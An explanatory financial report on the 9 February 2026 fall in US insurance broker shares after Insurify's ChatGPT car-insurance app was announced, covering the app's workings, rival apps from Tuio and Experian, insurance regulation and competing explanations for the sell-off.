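# Insurify's ChatGPT app and the fall in insurance broker shares of 9 February 2026

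## What happened to insurance broker shares on 9 February 2026?

On Monday 9 February 2026, shares in the largest US-listed insurance brokers fell 7% to 12% while the market as a whole rose. Ross (2026) reported for S&P Global that, before trading opened, the online insurance agent Insurify had announced an app for comparing car insurance inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. News also spread that OpenAI had approved a home insurance app from Tuio, a Spanish insurer. Willis Towers Watson fell the most of the big brokers and had its worst day since November 2008.

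### Brokers, insurers and commission

An insurer, which American sources often call a carrier, takes on a customer's risk. It collects premiums and pays if, for example, the customer's warehouse burns down. An insurance broker works for the customer, finding insurers willing to take the risk and negotiating price and wording with them, but carries none of the risk itself. For a manufacturer, the broker's staff compile an account of the factories, sales and past claims and take it to underwriters, the people at an insurer who decide which risks to accept and what to charge. The broker's staff negotiate limits and exclusions, and repeat the process when the policy comes up for renewal a year later. They usually help with claims too.

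An agent does a similar job but legally represents one or more insurers, not the buyer. Americans use "agent" and "broker" loosely, and many firms act as both. Insurify is an online agent. A driver enters details of a car and a driving record, the website shows prices from several insurers side by side, and Insurify earns money when the driver buys. The insurers set their rates beforehand, and nobody negotiates them.

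Both trades earn most of their income from commission, a share of the premium that the insurer gives them for bringing in the business. Suppose a bakery pays $10,000 a year for its cover and the commission is 12%. The broker gets $1,200 and the insurer keeps $8,800. In a soft market, when competition among insurers pushes rates down, the premium might fall to $9,000 at the next renewal, and the broker would get $1,080 for the same work. If the bakery goes straight to the insurer, the broker gets nothing. Shareholders feared this last case, which is called disintermediation. Large clients often pay their broker an agreed fee instead, and Yahoo Finance's *Insurance Brokers Stocks Q3 Teardown* describes a growing contribution from advisory work, but commissions and fees still rise and fall with premiums.

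Insurers pay agents large sums even for simple policies. Progressive, one of the biggest American car insurers, paid independent agents more than $6 billion in 2025, according to Fortune's *15 billion of the insurance industry is at risk from AI* (2026). Travelers paid about $3.35 billion and Hartford about $1.25 billion. Most of this business was insurance for individuals and small companies.

Personal lines are the policies that individuals and households buy, such as car and home insurance. Commercial lines are what businesses buy, from a shop's liability cover to a multinational's whole insurance programme. Applicants for car insurance answer much the same questions, and rival policies cover much the same things, so a list of prices gives buyers most of the information they need. Policies at the upper end of commercial lines are negotiated individually, so there is no such list. Farah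 Ismail, who heads commercial lines in WTW's insurance consulting arm, told Divine (2026), in *Stock Shock*, that most of the brokers' revenue comes from commercial lines. Ismail works for a broker, but Cindy Chen, an analyst at the credit research firm CreditSights, also told Ross that many large brokers serve different customers from the drivers Insurify was after.

The division between simple and complicated insurance only roughly matches the one between personal and commercial. *The Latest AI Selloff*, Alpert's article for Barron's, reported a note by Brian Meredith, an analyst at the bank UBS. Meredith wrote that people value advice when buying home insurance, as they do with commercial insurance, but increasingly buy products such as car and renters' insurance direct.

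Six brokers appear in most accounts of the day:

- Willis Towers Watson (WTW) combines insurance broking with consulting on pensions and employee benefits, and had revenue of $9.71 billion in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Willis Towers Watson PLC*.
- Aon arranges insurance and reinsurance (the cover that insurers buy for themselves) and sells human resources services; Morningstar's *Aon PLC* gives it about 60,000 employees.
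- Arthur J. Gallagher began in 1927 as a one-person agency and concentrates on mid-sized companies, as AJ Bell's *Arthur J Gallagher & Co (AJG)* describes it.
- Marsh, which traded for years as Marsh & McLennan, is the largest of the six. MSCI (2026), the index compiler, put its market value at $85.0 billion at the end of March.
- Brown & Brown also competes for mid-sized clients and is sensitive to the Florida property market, two points that Morgan Stanley raised in a downgrade covered by Barchart's *Why Brown & Brown (BRO) Stock Is Down Today*.
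- Ryan Specialty, which Patrick Ryan founded in 2010, is a wholesale broker: other brokers bring it the risks they find hard to place, as StockStory's *Ryan Specialty (NYSE:RYAN) Misses Q4 CY2025 Sales Expectations, Stock Drops 11.1%* (2026) explains.

### The closing prices

Most of the prices below come from three automated stock reports that Dow Jones Newswires published about half an hour after the close: *Willis Towers Watson PLC Stock Slides 12.1%, Underperforms Peers* (2026), *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Stock Falls 9.8%, Underperforms Peers* (2026) and *Brown & Brown Inc. Stock Slides 6.9%, Outperforms Peers* (2026). The figure for the insurance index comes from Bloomberg's report of the close, *Insurance Broker Stocks Sink as AI App Sparks Disruption Fears* (Hughes, 2026). MarshBerry, an investment bank and consultancy for insurance brokers, reported the day's fall in its own broker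 index in *Is AI rewriting the rules of insurance distribution and valuation?* (2026).

| Share or index | Close, 9 February 2026 | Change on the day |
|---|---|---|
| Willis Towers Watson | $290.09 | −12.1% |
| Arthur J. Gallagher | $217.79 | −9.8% |
| Aon | $310.34 | −9.3% |
| Ryan Specialty | about $44 | −7.9% |
| Marsh | $171.14 | −7.5% |
| Brown & Brown | $68.67 | −6.9% |
| MarshBerry Broker Composite | | −8.9% |
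| S&P 500 Insurance | | −3.9% |
| S&P 500 | 6,964.82 | +0.5% |

The 7.9% fall for Ryan Specialty is Divine's figure. StockStory's *Why Ryan Specialty (RYAN) Stock Is Falling Today* (2026) reported the share at $43.88 during the afternoon, down 8.3%, so a 7.9% fall means a close near $44. Ryan Specialty is not in the MarshBerry index, whose sixth member is the Baldwin Group, a smaller broker.

Published accounts disagree on whether Aon or Gallagher fell further. Hughes has Gallagher down 9.9% and Aon down 9.3%. Divine, writing in the magazine *Actuarial Review*, reverses the two figures, as does MarshBerry, whose index Divine cites and whose article may well be where the swap began. Closing prices support Hughes's order. *Arthur J. Gallagher Down Over 9%, on Pace for Largest Percent Decrease* (Dow Jones Newswires, 2026) reported Gallagher at $219.52 at 3.15 that afternoon, down $22.06, which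 puts Friday's close at $241.58. The share closed on Monday at $217.79, a loss of $23.79, or 9.85%, which explains why both 9.8% and 9.9% appear in print. Aon lost 9.27%.

Much of the remaining difference between reported figures probably comes from prices taken before the close. An hour before the end of trading, Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026) showed WTW down 12.3% and Gallagher down 9.15%; WTW then recovered a little and Gallagher fell further. Six weeks later, *Insurance Brokers Plunge on AI Fears* (2026), in the trade magazine Leader's Edge, gave falls of roughly 13% for WTW, 9.4% for Gallagher and 8.5% for Aon, none of which matches the close. Snape, in *AI vs brokers*, gave a range of 8% to 11% for the same three companies, but the largest fall was more than 11%. E*TRADE's *Disruption vs. interruption* (2026) overstated Gallagher's loss as more than 10%.

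Investors traded 2.0 million WTW shares, compared with a 50-day average of about 630,000, and volumes at Gallagher and Brown & Brown were nearly twice their averages. Gallagher and Brown & Brown had already fallen much further from their highs than WTW before that day. At Friday's close, WTW was only about 6% below its high for the past year, while Gallagher was 31% below its high and Brown & Brown 41%.

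### Why the insurance index fell less

The S&P 500 Insurance index lost 3.9%, its biggest drop since October. It fell less than half as much as the brokers, mostly because it consists mainly of insurers. In a similar index, MSCI's index of large and mid-sized American insurance companies, brokers made up 25.6% at the end of March 2026, property and casualty insurers 58% and life and health insurers 15%. With roughly those weights, an 8.9% fall in brokers would lower the whole index by about 2.3%, and the other companies would have had to fall by a little over 2% on average for the index to lose 3.9%.

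Many insurers' shares also fell, though less sharply than the brokers'. During the last hour of trading, Briefing.com reported that Travelers was down 2.9% for the day and Allstate 3.9%. At the close, the life insurer MetLife was down only 0.1%, while Aflac, which sells supplementary health cover and no car insurance, was down 3.4%. A threat to brokers need not harm insurers and could even help them, because an insurer that sells directly to customers saves the commission. Large banks' shares rose, so investors were not selling financial companies in general.

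### The comparison with November 2008

The earlier fall in WTW's record came in November 2008, during the financial crisis. The company was then Willis Group Holdings, the world's third-largest insurance broker, and would not merge with the consultancy Towers Watson for more than seven years. Share prices were collapsing around the world that month. Trading Economics' *S&P at the Lowest Level Since 1997* (2008) reports that on 20 November the S&P 500 fell 6.7% to its lowest level in 11 years, and each of its ten main industry groups lost at least 3%. Willis had also published its third-quarter results that autumn and cut its forecast for the year. Bloomberg's *Willis shares plummet after profits decline 46%* describes an 18% drop during trading after that news.

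WTW's shares fell on 9 February 2026 even though the market rose. They did 12.6 percentage points worse than the S&P 500, and a falling market can't explain any of the loss.

Only WTW's fall was its largest since 2008. Gallagher lost 15.24% on 18 March 2020, early in the pandemic, and 9 February was its largest fall since then. By E*TRADE's count, Aon had lost 9% or more on only nine other days in 25 years. Robinson (2026), in *The February 9 Fallacy*, an essay on the University of Wisconsin business school's website, calls the day the brokerage sector's most significant sell-off since the 2008 financial crisis. That seems to apply WTW's record to the whole sector, and it is wrong for Gallagher at least.

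### How much value the brokers lost

Robinson also puts the loss in market value at more than $20 billion, without giving a source. The figure is easy to check roughly by multiplying each company's fall in share price by its number of shares and adding the results.

WTW's shares fell by $39.95 each on 9 February. The company had 94.5 million shares outstanding on 20 February, according to its annual report (WTW, 2026), so its market value fell by about $3.8 billion. Aon's shares fell by about $31.70 each, a loss of $6.9 billion based on its average of 216.5 million shares for the last quarter of 2025, which includes shares it may still have to issue, for instance to staff (Aon, 2026). Gallagher's shares fell by $23.79 each, a loss of $6.1 billion based on the 257.1 million shares listed in CapEdge's *Arthur J. Gallagher & Co. Share Price*.

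The estimate for Marsh is rougher. If its value after the fall was close to the $85.0 billion that MSCI recorded seven weeks later, the 7.5% drop cost its shareholders about $6.9 billion. If the $85.0 billion figure is off by 10%, the estimated loss changes by only $0.7 billion.

The four companies together lost about $23.7 billion in market value. Ryan Specialty lost roughly another half a billion, based on the $5.54 billion market value StockStory gave three days later, and Brown & Brown's loss adds to the total. "More than $20 billion" is therefore correct, and if anything a little low. These are paper losses, and no one has shown that any broker lost a client or a commission that day because of the app.

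### The next day in Australia and Europe

The selling spread to Australia on Tuesday. Shares in the broker Steadfast fell 9.5%, its rival AUB fell 6.1%, and the insurer Insurance Australia Group fell 6.2%, according to Market Matters' *Insurance stocks*.

Europe's reaction was milder. In *European insurer stocks slide after US brokers selloff on AI concerns*, Masoni (2026) reported for Reuters that the insurance sector of the STOXX 600, an index of large European companies, was down by as much as 1.9% early in the morning. By mid-afternoon the loss had narrowed to 1.3%, still the worst of any sector. The STOXX 600 as a whole ended the day down 0.1% (Sharecast News, 2026). Afternoon prices in *European insurer stocks slide after AI concerns hit US rivals* (Masoni and Raitano, 2026) showed Hiscox down 3.7%, and Mapfre, Admiral, Aviva and AXA down between 1.6% and 3%. All five are insurers that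 carry risk themselves, so their falls are better compared with those of Travelers and Allstate than with those of the brokers Aon and WTW.

One British company, Mony Group, fell as sharply as WTW. Mony, which owns the price comparison site Moneysupermarket, dropped 12%, while Future, which owns the rival site GoCompare, lost 3.6%. Price comparison sites show drivers several insurers' prices and earn a commission or referral fee on each sale, which is nearly the same business as Insurify's. Dan Coatsworth, head of markets at the investment platform AJ Bell, told Masoni and Raitano that investors seemed worried that people would get their insurance through ChatGPT instead. He thought the selling was a knee-jerk reaction.

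## What could the Insurify app do when it was launched?

The app that Insurify launched inside ChatGPT in February 2026 covered only car insurance. A driver could describe a car and a driving record, see roughly what several insurers would charge, and read customers' reviews of those insurers. To get a firm price or buy a policy, the driver had to go to Insurify's own website, which had produced quotes for years.

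### Insurify's business

Snejina Zacharia and Giorgos Zacharia founded Insurify, based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and are its co-chief executives. According to Motive Partners' *Insurify Launches Industry-First ChatGPT Insurance Comparison App* (2026), an investor's copy of the launch announcement, Insurify holds agent's licences in all 50 states and Washington, D.C., and has more than 500 connections to insurers' systems. It had produced over 196 million quotes since 2016. It also sells home, pet and renters' insurance, and customers can speak to a licensed human agent if they prefer.

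Insurify gets a commission only when someone buys, so it earned nothing from ChatGPT users who looked at estimates and left. The app made money only by bringing buyers to Insurify's website, and those buyers still went through an intermediary. If the app took a sale from another agent, the commission went to Insurify instead, and the insurer saved nothing.

### From a question to a policy

Insurify's guide to the app gives the example of a driver in Phoenix with a 2016 Honda CR-V. To get a price in February, this driver would open ChatGPT's app directory, a list of outside companies' services, find Insurify and select "Connect". ChatGPT would then show which types of data it might share with Insurify and provide the privacy policy. OpenAI's *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) describes this step for every new app.

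Next the driver started a new chat, typed "@Insurify" and asked what cover would cost, giving at least the car and the city. Insurify advised users to add their age, credit history, driving record and the cover they wanted for a more accurate estimate. The app then showed estimated prices from local insurers side by side. It also drew on more than 70,000 customer reviews, so the driver could ask whether Allstate or Liberty Mutual was better in a given state and compare them on service and discounts as well as price.

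A driver who liked one of the prices could continue to Insurify's website. There Insurify collected the remaining information, got full quotes directly from the insurers' systems, and completed the sale as the driver's agent. Insurify said the app stored nothing that users typed unless they continued to the website.

An estimate is a likely price for someone like the applicant. A quote is a price for that particular applicant, and a bindable quote is one at which the insurer will issue the policy. The February app gave only estimates, though Insurify's marketing blurred the difference with the phrase "quote estimates". The driver in Phoenix might have seen $150 a month in the chat and $175 on the website, after an insurer found a speeding ticket the driver had forgotten to mention. Neither ChatGPT nor the app checked such details.

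In *AI for insurance brokers and platforms*, a note for the investment research firm Edison, Shah correctly told investors that Insurify gave no binding quote. He also wrote that it "scrapes the web for quotes", but Insurify said that the app drew on its database of past quotes and that the full quotes on its website came through direct connections to insurers.

Giorgos Zacharia said in Insurance Journal's *Insurify’s Founders Discuss Evolution of Insurance Shopping With AI* (2026) that the app was limited to estimates because real-time quotes require personal information, and passing it through a chatbot raised privacy and security concerns. OpenAI's *Apps SDK*, as it stood in April 2026, also told developers to collect as little data as possible and barred them from asking for precise addresses or government identifiers such as social security numbers. A firm car insurance quote usually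 needs the address where the car is kept, and often a driving licence number.

Those rules can't have been an absolute obstacle, however. In August 2026 Insurify released a second version that gave real-time quotes inside the chat in 11 states, and the rules still appeared in OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* that November.

### How a ChatGPT app works

Without an app, ChatGPT could explain car insurance in general terms or search public web pages, but it had no access to Insurify's data. An app supplies that access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a public standard for connecting AI models to outside services. The outside company runs a server, a computer that answers requests over the internet. OpenAI's *What is MCP?* describes the exchange in three parts:

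1. The server sends ChatGPT a list of its tools, the functions that it can perform. Each has a description and a fixed format for the information going in and coming out.
2. When a user's request matches one of these tools, the language model selects it and sends the server a request with the user's details filled in.
3. The server does the work and returns structured data, meaning labelled values and not free text. It can attach a display, such as a table of prices, which ChatGPT shows in the conversation.

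In the Phoenix example, ChatGPT would turn a sentence about a 2016 Honda CR-V into values for the year, make and model. Insurify's server would match them against its data and send back a list of insurers with an estimated price for each. ChatGPT can read that list too, so the driver could ask it about the second-cheapest insurer.

The prices came from Insurify, not from the language model. The model could still introduce errors, for instance by sending Insurify the wrong year or describing a policy badly to the user. Insurify received only what the model passed on, because OpenAI forbids apps to retrieve the whole conversation.

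Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, introduced MCP in November 2024. According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025), ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot had adopted it within about a year, and there were more than 10,000 active public MCP servers. Anthropic then handed the standard to a fund under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software.

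The standard is open, so Insurify had no exclusive technology for reaching ChatGPT users. Any agent or insurer with a price database could build a similar server and reuse much of the work for other chatbots. "We just happen to be the first ones," Giorgos Zacharia told Ross, adding that many other brokers would bring out their own versions.

### Whether ChatGPT users would find the app

Insurify's announcement mentioned ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users. They could all in principle have connected the app, but most had no reason to know it existed. When OpenAI opened the directory to outside developers in December 2025, it said that a connected app would start when the user mentioned it by name or picked it from a menu, and that it was only "experimenting" with having ChatGPT bring up relevant apps by itself. OpenAI's developer guide *User Interaction* likewise guaranteed an app's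 appearance only if the user began the request with its name. Otherwise, the app might appear as a suggestion.

The suggestions did not work well at first. Raphaël Vullierme co-founded WaniWani, which builds the software that connects insurers to chatbots and powered the Tuio app. On 23 March, six weeks after the fall in broker shares, he told Divine that the suggestion feature was "not working very well", so users had to install an app or type its name. His business depends on people using these apps, which makes the admission more believable. Someone who simply asked ChatGPT for cheap car insurance in February could easily have received an ordinary answer that did not mention Insurify.

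OpenAI later made this easier. By late November 2026, ChatGPT automatically used any relevant plugin (the new name for what users install from the directory) that the user had already installed, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

### The Tuio and Experian apps

Two other insurance apps appeared in ChatGPT at about the same time. One, from Tuio, was for home insurance in Spain. Carrier Management, a trade magazine, compared the apps' entries in the directory and reproduced a sample question about the price of insuring a 75-square-metre rental in Madrid. Tuio's app outlined a policy, explained its terms and let the user change the limits. It showed only Tuio's policies, so the user could not compare insurers.

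Tuio promised more in its publicity than in its directory entry. Insurance Edge's *OpenAI Approves First AI App by an Insurer on ChatGPT*, which appears to reproduce the announcement, says the app gives an "accurate, personalized quote" in real time and that users will soon be able to buy inside the conversation. In the directory, Tuio described the policy outline as non-binding and the price as an estimate, and sent users to its own sales channels for an official quote. Promising purchases also conflicted with OpenAI's rules, which allowed apps to sell only physical goods and, as a standard approach, required them to send buyers to the developer's own website to pay. Both restrictions were still in the guidelines in November 2026.

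"Insurer" is probably too strong a word for Tuio, though the company and most reports used it. Carrier Management found two Tuio companies named on the company's website. One is a licensed distributor. The other is a managing general agent, a firm that sells and often prices policies on an insurer's behalf, and it has an agreement with Allianz Direct. Under such an arrangement, the insurer carries the risk.

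Experian, best known for its credit reports, also offered American car insurance but asked for less information than Insurify. Users typed in a ZIP code and saw estimated rates for that area from at least 37 insurers, according to Experian (2026). Because the estimates were based only on a ZIP code, they couldn't reflect the driver's age or accidents. For a personalised quote, users went to Experian's website, where a licensed subsidiary, Gabi Personal Insurance Agency, handled the sale. Experian said it planned to let customers move towards bindable cover inside ChatGPT.

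| | Insurify | Tuio | Experian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Car, United States | Home, Spain | Car, United States |
| Policies shown | Several insurers' | Tuio's own | 37 or more insurers' |
| Starting information | Car, location and driver's details | Details of the home | ZIP code |
| Result in the chat | Personalised estimates and reviews | Policy outline and estimate | Estimates for the area |
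| Firm quote and purchase | Insurify's website | Tuio's own sales channels | Experian's website |

### Which app was first?

Insurify called its product the insurance industry's first ChatGPT app and one of the first 100 apps in the directory. Tuio said its app was the first from an insurance provider. Both claims can be true, because Insurify is an agent that compares other companies' policies and Tuio sells policies under its own name. Tuio's announcement acknowledged that OpenAI had approved Insurify's app the week before. FinTech Global's *Tuio and WaniWani bring real-time home insurance quoting to ChatGPT* puts Insurify's approval shortly after Tuio's, which seems to be a misreading of that announcement.

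Experian's app makes Insurify's claim to be first harder to confirm. Experian announced its app on 12 February, but Carrier Management found it in the directory on 10 February, and it may have been there for some days. Before publishing, Carrier Management could not get a statement from OpenAI about which app came first. Experian did not claim to be first, so Insurify's claim is probably right, but the evidence for it comes mainly from Insurify.

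Several reports also credited OpenAI with a statement that Tuio and WaniWani almost certainly wrote. Divine writes that an OpenAI statement "boasted" that an insurance provider could now offer quotes inside an AI platform. InsurTech Insights' *OpenAI Approves First Insurer-Built AI App on ChatGPT*, which FinTech Global cites as its source, makes the same attribution. But Wells (2026), in *OpenAI approves insurer-built AI app on ChatGPT*, credited neighbouring passages of the same text to Tuio. Insurance Edge published a version in which the sentences appear alongside WaniWani's sales figures and its list of forthcoming apps, and which does not name OpenAI as their author.

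The mistake made a supplier's publicity look like a plan by OpenAI to sell insurance. OpenAI's approval meant that an app had passed the quality, safety and privacy review required of every app in the directory. OpenAI forbids developers to imply that it endorses their apps, and Experian's announcement included a disclaimer of any such endorsement.

### The launch dates

Insurify told Hughes that its app went live on Tuesday 3 February, six days before the announcement of 9 February. Some reports treated the launch and the announcement as one event. ProgramBusiness' *Insurify Launches ChatGPT-Based Insurance Comparison Application* (2026) says the app became available on 9 February, while Insurance Journal's *AI Disruption* (2026) says the news broke on 3 February.

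Two other reports support the company's dates. According to Tuio's announcement, which Wells covered on 9 February, Insurify's app had been approved the previous week. Agency Checklists' *Insurify Launches ChatGPT App for Car Insurance Comparison and Quote Estimates* (2026) covered Insurify's announcement as new on 9 February. The app had therefore been in the directory for most of a trading week before the company publicised it. Snejina Zacharia later told Insurance Journal that Insurify had considered it a "tiny announcement".

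### Licences and AI rules

US states regulate insurance and require a licence from anyone who sells, solicits or negotiates it. Under the model law that most states follow, soliciting includes urging someone to apply for a particular kind of insurance from a particular company. A business can therefore need a licence even if the sale happens elsewhere. Insurify already had licences in every state and Experian had a licensed agency, so both could launch apps in ChatGPT under existing law.

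A chatbot can't hold an insurance licence. Snejina Zacharia said that Insurify's technology had scored 100% on the licensing exam, but that the company wasn't using this because regulators would have to approve it. OpenAI's own position is less clear, because a regulator could ask whether it was soliciting insurance without a licence if ChatGPT itself urged a driver to apply for an Allstate policy. The February apps largely avoided this problem because a licensed agency supplied the American estimates and completed any sale on its own website.

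States also have rules on how insurers use AI. Colorado's 2021 law, SB 21-169, requires insurers to show that their AI systems do not unfairly discriminate against consumers. Divine notes that this burden falls on insurers and the technology companies they use, and argues that an app offering quotes in ChatGPT would face stricter requirements in Colorado than in most states. That seems right for an app that helps to set a price. It applies much less to Insurify's February version, which estimated prices that insurers had set by their own methods and left the actual quote to the website.

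The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators coordinate, cannot pass laws. It writes templates that each state may adopt, including a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. In 2026 its main project in this area was the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a common set of questions for regulators examining how an insurer uses and oversees AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* stresses that the supplement is not a certification, a rating system or a new law.

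Twelve states began testing the supplement in March, and the NAIC planned to continue the trial through September. It was also widening the trial's scope (Law360, *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*). According to NAIC minutes (2026), regulators wanted tighter definitions to match the model bulletin. Later NAIC papers set out two rounds of public comment before a planned adoption at the autumn meeting, scheduled for 14–17 November in Dallas (*NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting*, 2026). The questions are for insurers, so they mostly don't cover an agent's app inside a chatbot, which state licensing controls more directly.

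Divine contrasts this patchwork with the single European framework under which Tuio operates in Spain. The EU's Insurance Distribution Directive sets common minimum standards for anyone selling insurance, and a firm registered in one member country can sell in others after notifying the authorities. Shah, however, sees European law as the greater obstacle, because the EU protects personal data more strictly and countries add their own rules. In Germany, for example, only registered intermediaries may give insurance advice, and car insurers ask applicants for about 60 pieces of information. An app like Tuio's may need fewer approvals to spread across Europe than across the United States, but it would still have to adapt to each country's rules.

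## Was the app the cause of the fall?

Insurify's announcement probably helped start the selling on 9 February, but a car insurance app is a poor explanation for falls of 7% to 12% at companies that mainly arrange cover for businesses. Tuio announced its app the same day. New tools from Anthropic had set off a fall in software and other shares the week before, and the brokers' own growth was slowing. Over the next three days, shares in wealth managers, commercial property firms and freight companies fell about as sharply, with no insurance news.

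### Insurify or Tuio?

Insurify's app had been live since Tuesday 3 February, but the big fall came only on Monday 9 February, when the company announced the app to the press. The timing therefore fits Insurify's announcement rather than the launch, but it fits Tuio's announcement equally well.

Reporters focused on different companies. Hughes and Ross wrote about Insurify and did not mention Tuio, while Alpert blamed Tuio for the fall. Wells (2026), in *Analysts flag broker selloff as ‘overdone’ following OpenAI insurance app approval*, said the fall was "widely attributed" to the story about Tuio on Wells's own website. All four relied on analysts or executives, and none quoted an investor who had sold shares.

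Tuio's app couldn't take customers from American brokers because, as Divine notes, it was not available to users in the United States. But it was a more worrying example than Insurify's, because Insurify is itself an intermediary, whereas Tuio sells policies under its own name, with no independent broker involved. Tuio's technology supplier, WaniWani, also had more than a dozen other insurance apps awaiting approval, according to FinTech Global. The investment bank KBW, one of several whose notes Wells collected, thought the fall excessive but said that the Tuio news helped to explain it, because investors feared that insurers would reach customers at the start of their search.

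Insurers' share prices later that week support KBW's explanation. Ross reported that an S&P index of insurance brokers had lost 10.7% between the previous Friday and Thursday's close. The wider insurance index, which includes the brokers, was down only 1.3%. If brokers made up about a quarter of it, the other companies had gained nearly 2% on average. Investors had apparently decided within days that the threat was to brokers, not insurers.

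### Measuring one day's effect

Economists use a method called an event study to separate the effect of news from the ordinary movement of the market. They estimate how a share usually moves with the market, work out what return that would predict for the day, and subtract the prediction from the actual return. The remainder is the abnormal return. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which applies the method to AI news from February 2026, gives this formula:

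$$AR_{it} = R_{it} - (\alpha_i + \beta_i R_{mt})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is the return on share $i$ on day $t$, and $R_{mt}$ is the return on a benchmark, such as the S&P 500. Beta ($\beta_i$) is how far the share usually moves when the benchmark moves by 1%. Alpha ($\alpha_i$) is the share's average return on a day when the benchmark doesn't move. The paper estimates both from a period about 120 to 20 trading days before the event, so that the event can't distort them. For 9 February, that period would run from mid-August 2025 to early January 2026.

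WTW's shares fell 12.1% that day, while the S&P 500 rose 0.5%. We assume a fairly low beta of 0.6, because companies need insurance in good years and bad. We set alpha at zero because it is tiny over a single day.

$$AR = -12.1\% - (0 + 0.6 \times 0.5\%) = -12.4\%$$

The assumed beta hardly matters because the market moved so little. A beta of zero gives −12.1%, and a beta of 1 gives −12.6%.

Ordinary trading does not explain WTW's fall. If the share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% (about 24% a year), which is plausible for a large, stable company, the abnormal return was about eight times the normal daily movement. With a standard deviation of 2.5%, it would still be five times. The share's history supports the same conclusion without any assumption, since WTW had no worse day in the roughly 4,300 trading days after November 2008.

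Using other insurance companies as the benchmark changes the result more. They fell by a little over 2% on average on 9 February, so with a beta of 1, WTW's abnormal return shrinks to about −10%. That figure leaves out any part of WTW's fall that came from investors' fears about insurance as a whole.

An event study cannot separate two pieces of news that arrive together. The −12.4% includes investors' response to Insurify and Tuio, and also to Anthropic's tools if investors were still working out the consequences of those. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* had the same problem. CNBC covered Anthropic's tools for updating old computer code on 23 February, one day before the paper's main event, so the paper left 23 February out of its results to avoid counting the same news twice. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), a study of share prices after two Chinese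 AI releases, calls its conclusion an interpretation rather than a causal finding because of the limits of its event windows.

Comparing companies is more useful than testing the date of the app's launch, 3 February, because the market fall that followed Anthropic's release began the same day. If investors were afraid of car insurance apps, their heaviest selling should have been of shares in companies that sell car insurance.

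### Companies that sell to households

Some of them did fall furthest. According to Alpert, Goosehead, an American agency that concentrates on personal lines, was down 25% by Wednesday, while Marsh and Ryan Specialty were down about 5%. In Britain, Mony fell as much on Tuesday as WTW had on Monday, but Future, which is mainly a magazine publisher, fell much less.

Insurify's app does not easily explain the fall in Mony's shares. Ross Broadfoot, an analyst at RBC Capital Markets, pointed out in a note quoted by Ross that British comparison sites had always offered prices people could act on. Insurify was bringing such prices to the United States, so Broadfoot called it a change to one domestic market and "not a global phenomenon". British sites could also build their own chatbot apps. Mony's shareholders were probably reacting to the prospect of people shopping through ChatGPT, whichever company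 supplied the prices.

Among the large brokers, the size of the falls did not match exposure to personal lines. Alpert classed Brown & Brown with Goosehead as a company involved in personal lines, but Brown & Brown fell least of the six on Monday. WTW, which works mainly for businesses, fell most. By Thursday, Brown & Brown was down only 3.6% for the week, according to Ross, while Gallagher, which concentrates on mid-sized companies, was down 17.9%.

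The idea behind the app therefore probably explains a good part of the fall at companies like Goosehead and Mony, and much less of it at the commercial brokers. Cindy Chen of CreditSights told Ross that the selling had more to do with later AI products that might replace brokers in their core business.

### Anthropic's tools

On Friday 30 January, Anthropic released 11 plugins for Claude Cowork, a version of its chatbot that plans and carries out office work. Each plugin prepares Claude for a particular kind of work, such as sales, finance or law. The legal plugin reviews contracts and marks each clause green, yellow or red, according to the newsletter The AI Corner.

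The Russell 1000, an index of large American companies, fell 2.5% between Tuesday and Thursday of the next week. In *The US market's take on AI disruption*, Barnes and Raghavan (2026) of the index company FTSE Russell named Anthropic's tools as the apparent trigger. Software was among the worst-performing sectors, along with services in finance, property, media and medicine. Barnes and Raghavan cautioned that company results published that week also moved prices.

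Cowork is closer than Insurify's app to the daily work of a commercial broker. An insurance policy is a contract, and a broker's staff spend much of their time comparing wordings and preparing documents for underwriters. Matthew Palazola, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, told Hughes that investors might be worried about both Insurify and Anthropic. He thought the tools could threaten some of the brokers' consulting work but would, on balance, make brokers more productive.

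The amount of consulting a broker does only partly matches how far its shares fell. WTW, which has a large pensions and benefits consultancy, fell most. But Marsh, which owns the consultancies Mercer and Oliver Wyman, fell less than Gallagher. Ryan Specialty, a wholesale broker that does little consulting, fell slightly more than Marsh.

The dates also suggest that the tools were not the only cause. Investors had known about them for over a week, and by Friday 6 February the market had largely recovered. WTW's shares were then still within about 6% of their high, so the tools could not have lowered them by more than that. Goldman Sachs, in a note that Wells quoted, called 9 February arguably the first clear case of an AI story affecting insurance brokers. More plausibly, investors had learned from the previous week's losses to sell quickly when an AI product appeared in a new industry, and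 on Monday one appeared in insurance.

### The brokers' slowing business

Insurance brokers' shares had done badly for a year before Insurify launched its app. MarshBerry's *Q2 2026 M&A Trends* (2026) records that the firm's broker index fell 7.1% in 2025, while the S&P 500 rose 16.6%. The decline continued into 2026. Alpert put the sector's loss for 2026 at more than 15% by 11 February, and well over a third of that loss probably came on days other than Monday 9 February.

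The main reason was the soft market, in which commercial insurance rates were falling, especially for property. In the excess and surplus market, which covers risks that ordinary insurers turn down, property rates were generally 15% to 30% lower in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to MarshBerry (2026). Patrick Ryan of Ryan Specialty said he had never seen market sentiment change so fast in more than 60 years in the industry.

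Lower rates slowed brokers' organic growth, which is revenue growth excluding acquisitions and, usually, currency movements. The table gives MarshBerry's figures, with the brokers ordered from the largest share price fall on 9 February to the smallest.

| Broker | Organic growth, Q3 2025 | Organic growth, Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Willis Towers Watson | 5% | 6% |
| Arthur J. Gallagher | 4.8% | 5% |
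| Aon | 7% | 5% |
| Ryan Specialty | 15% | 6.6% |
| Marsh | 4% | 4% |
| Brown & Brown | 3.5% | −2.8% |

Brokers with better results generally saw their shares fall more, the opposite of what we would expect if poor results had caused the fall. WTW and Gallagher were the only two whose growth had improved, and their shares fell most. Brown & Brown, the only one with negative organic growth, fell least. Ryan Specialty did not publish its fourth-quarter figures until later that week.

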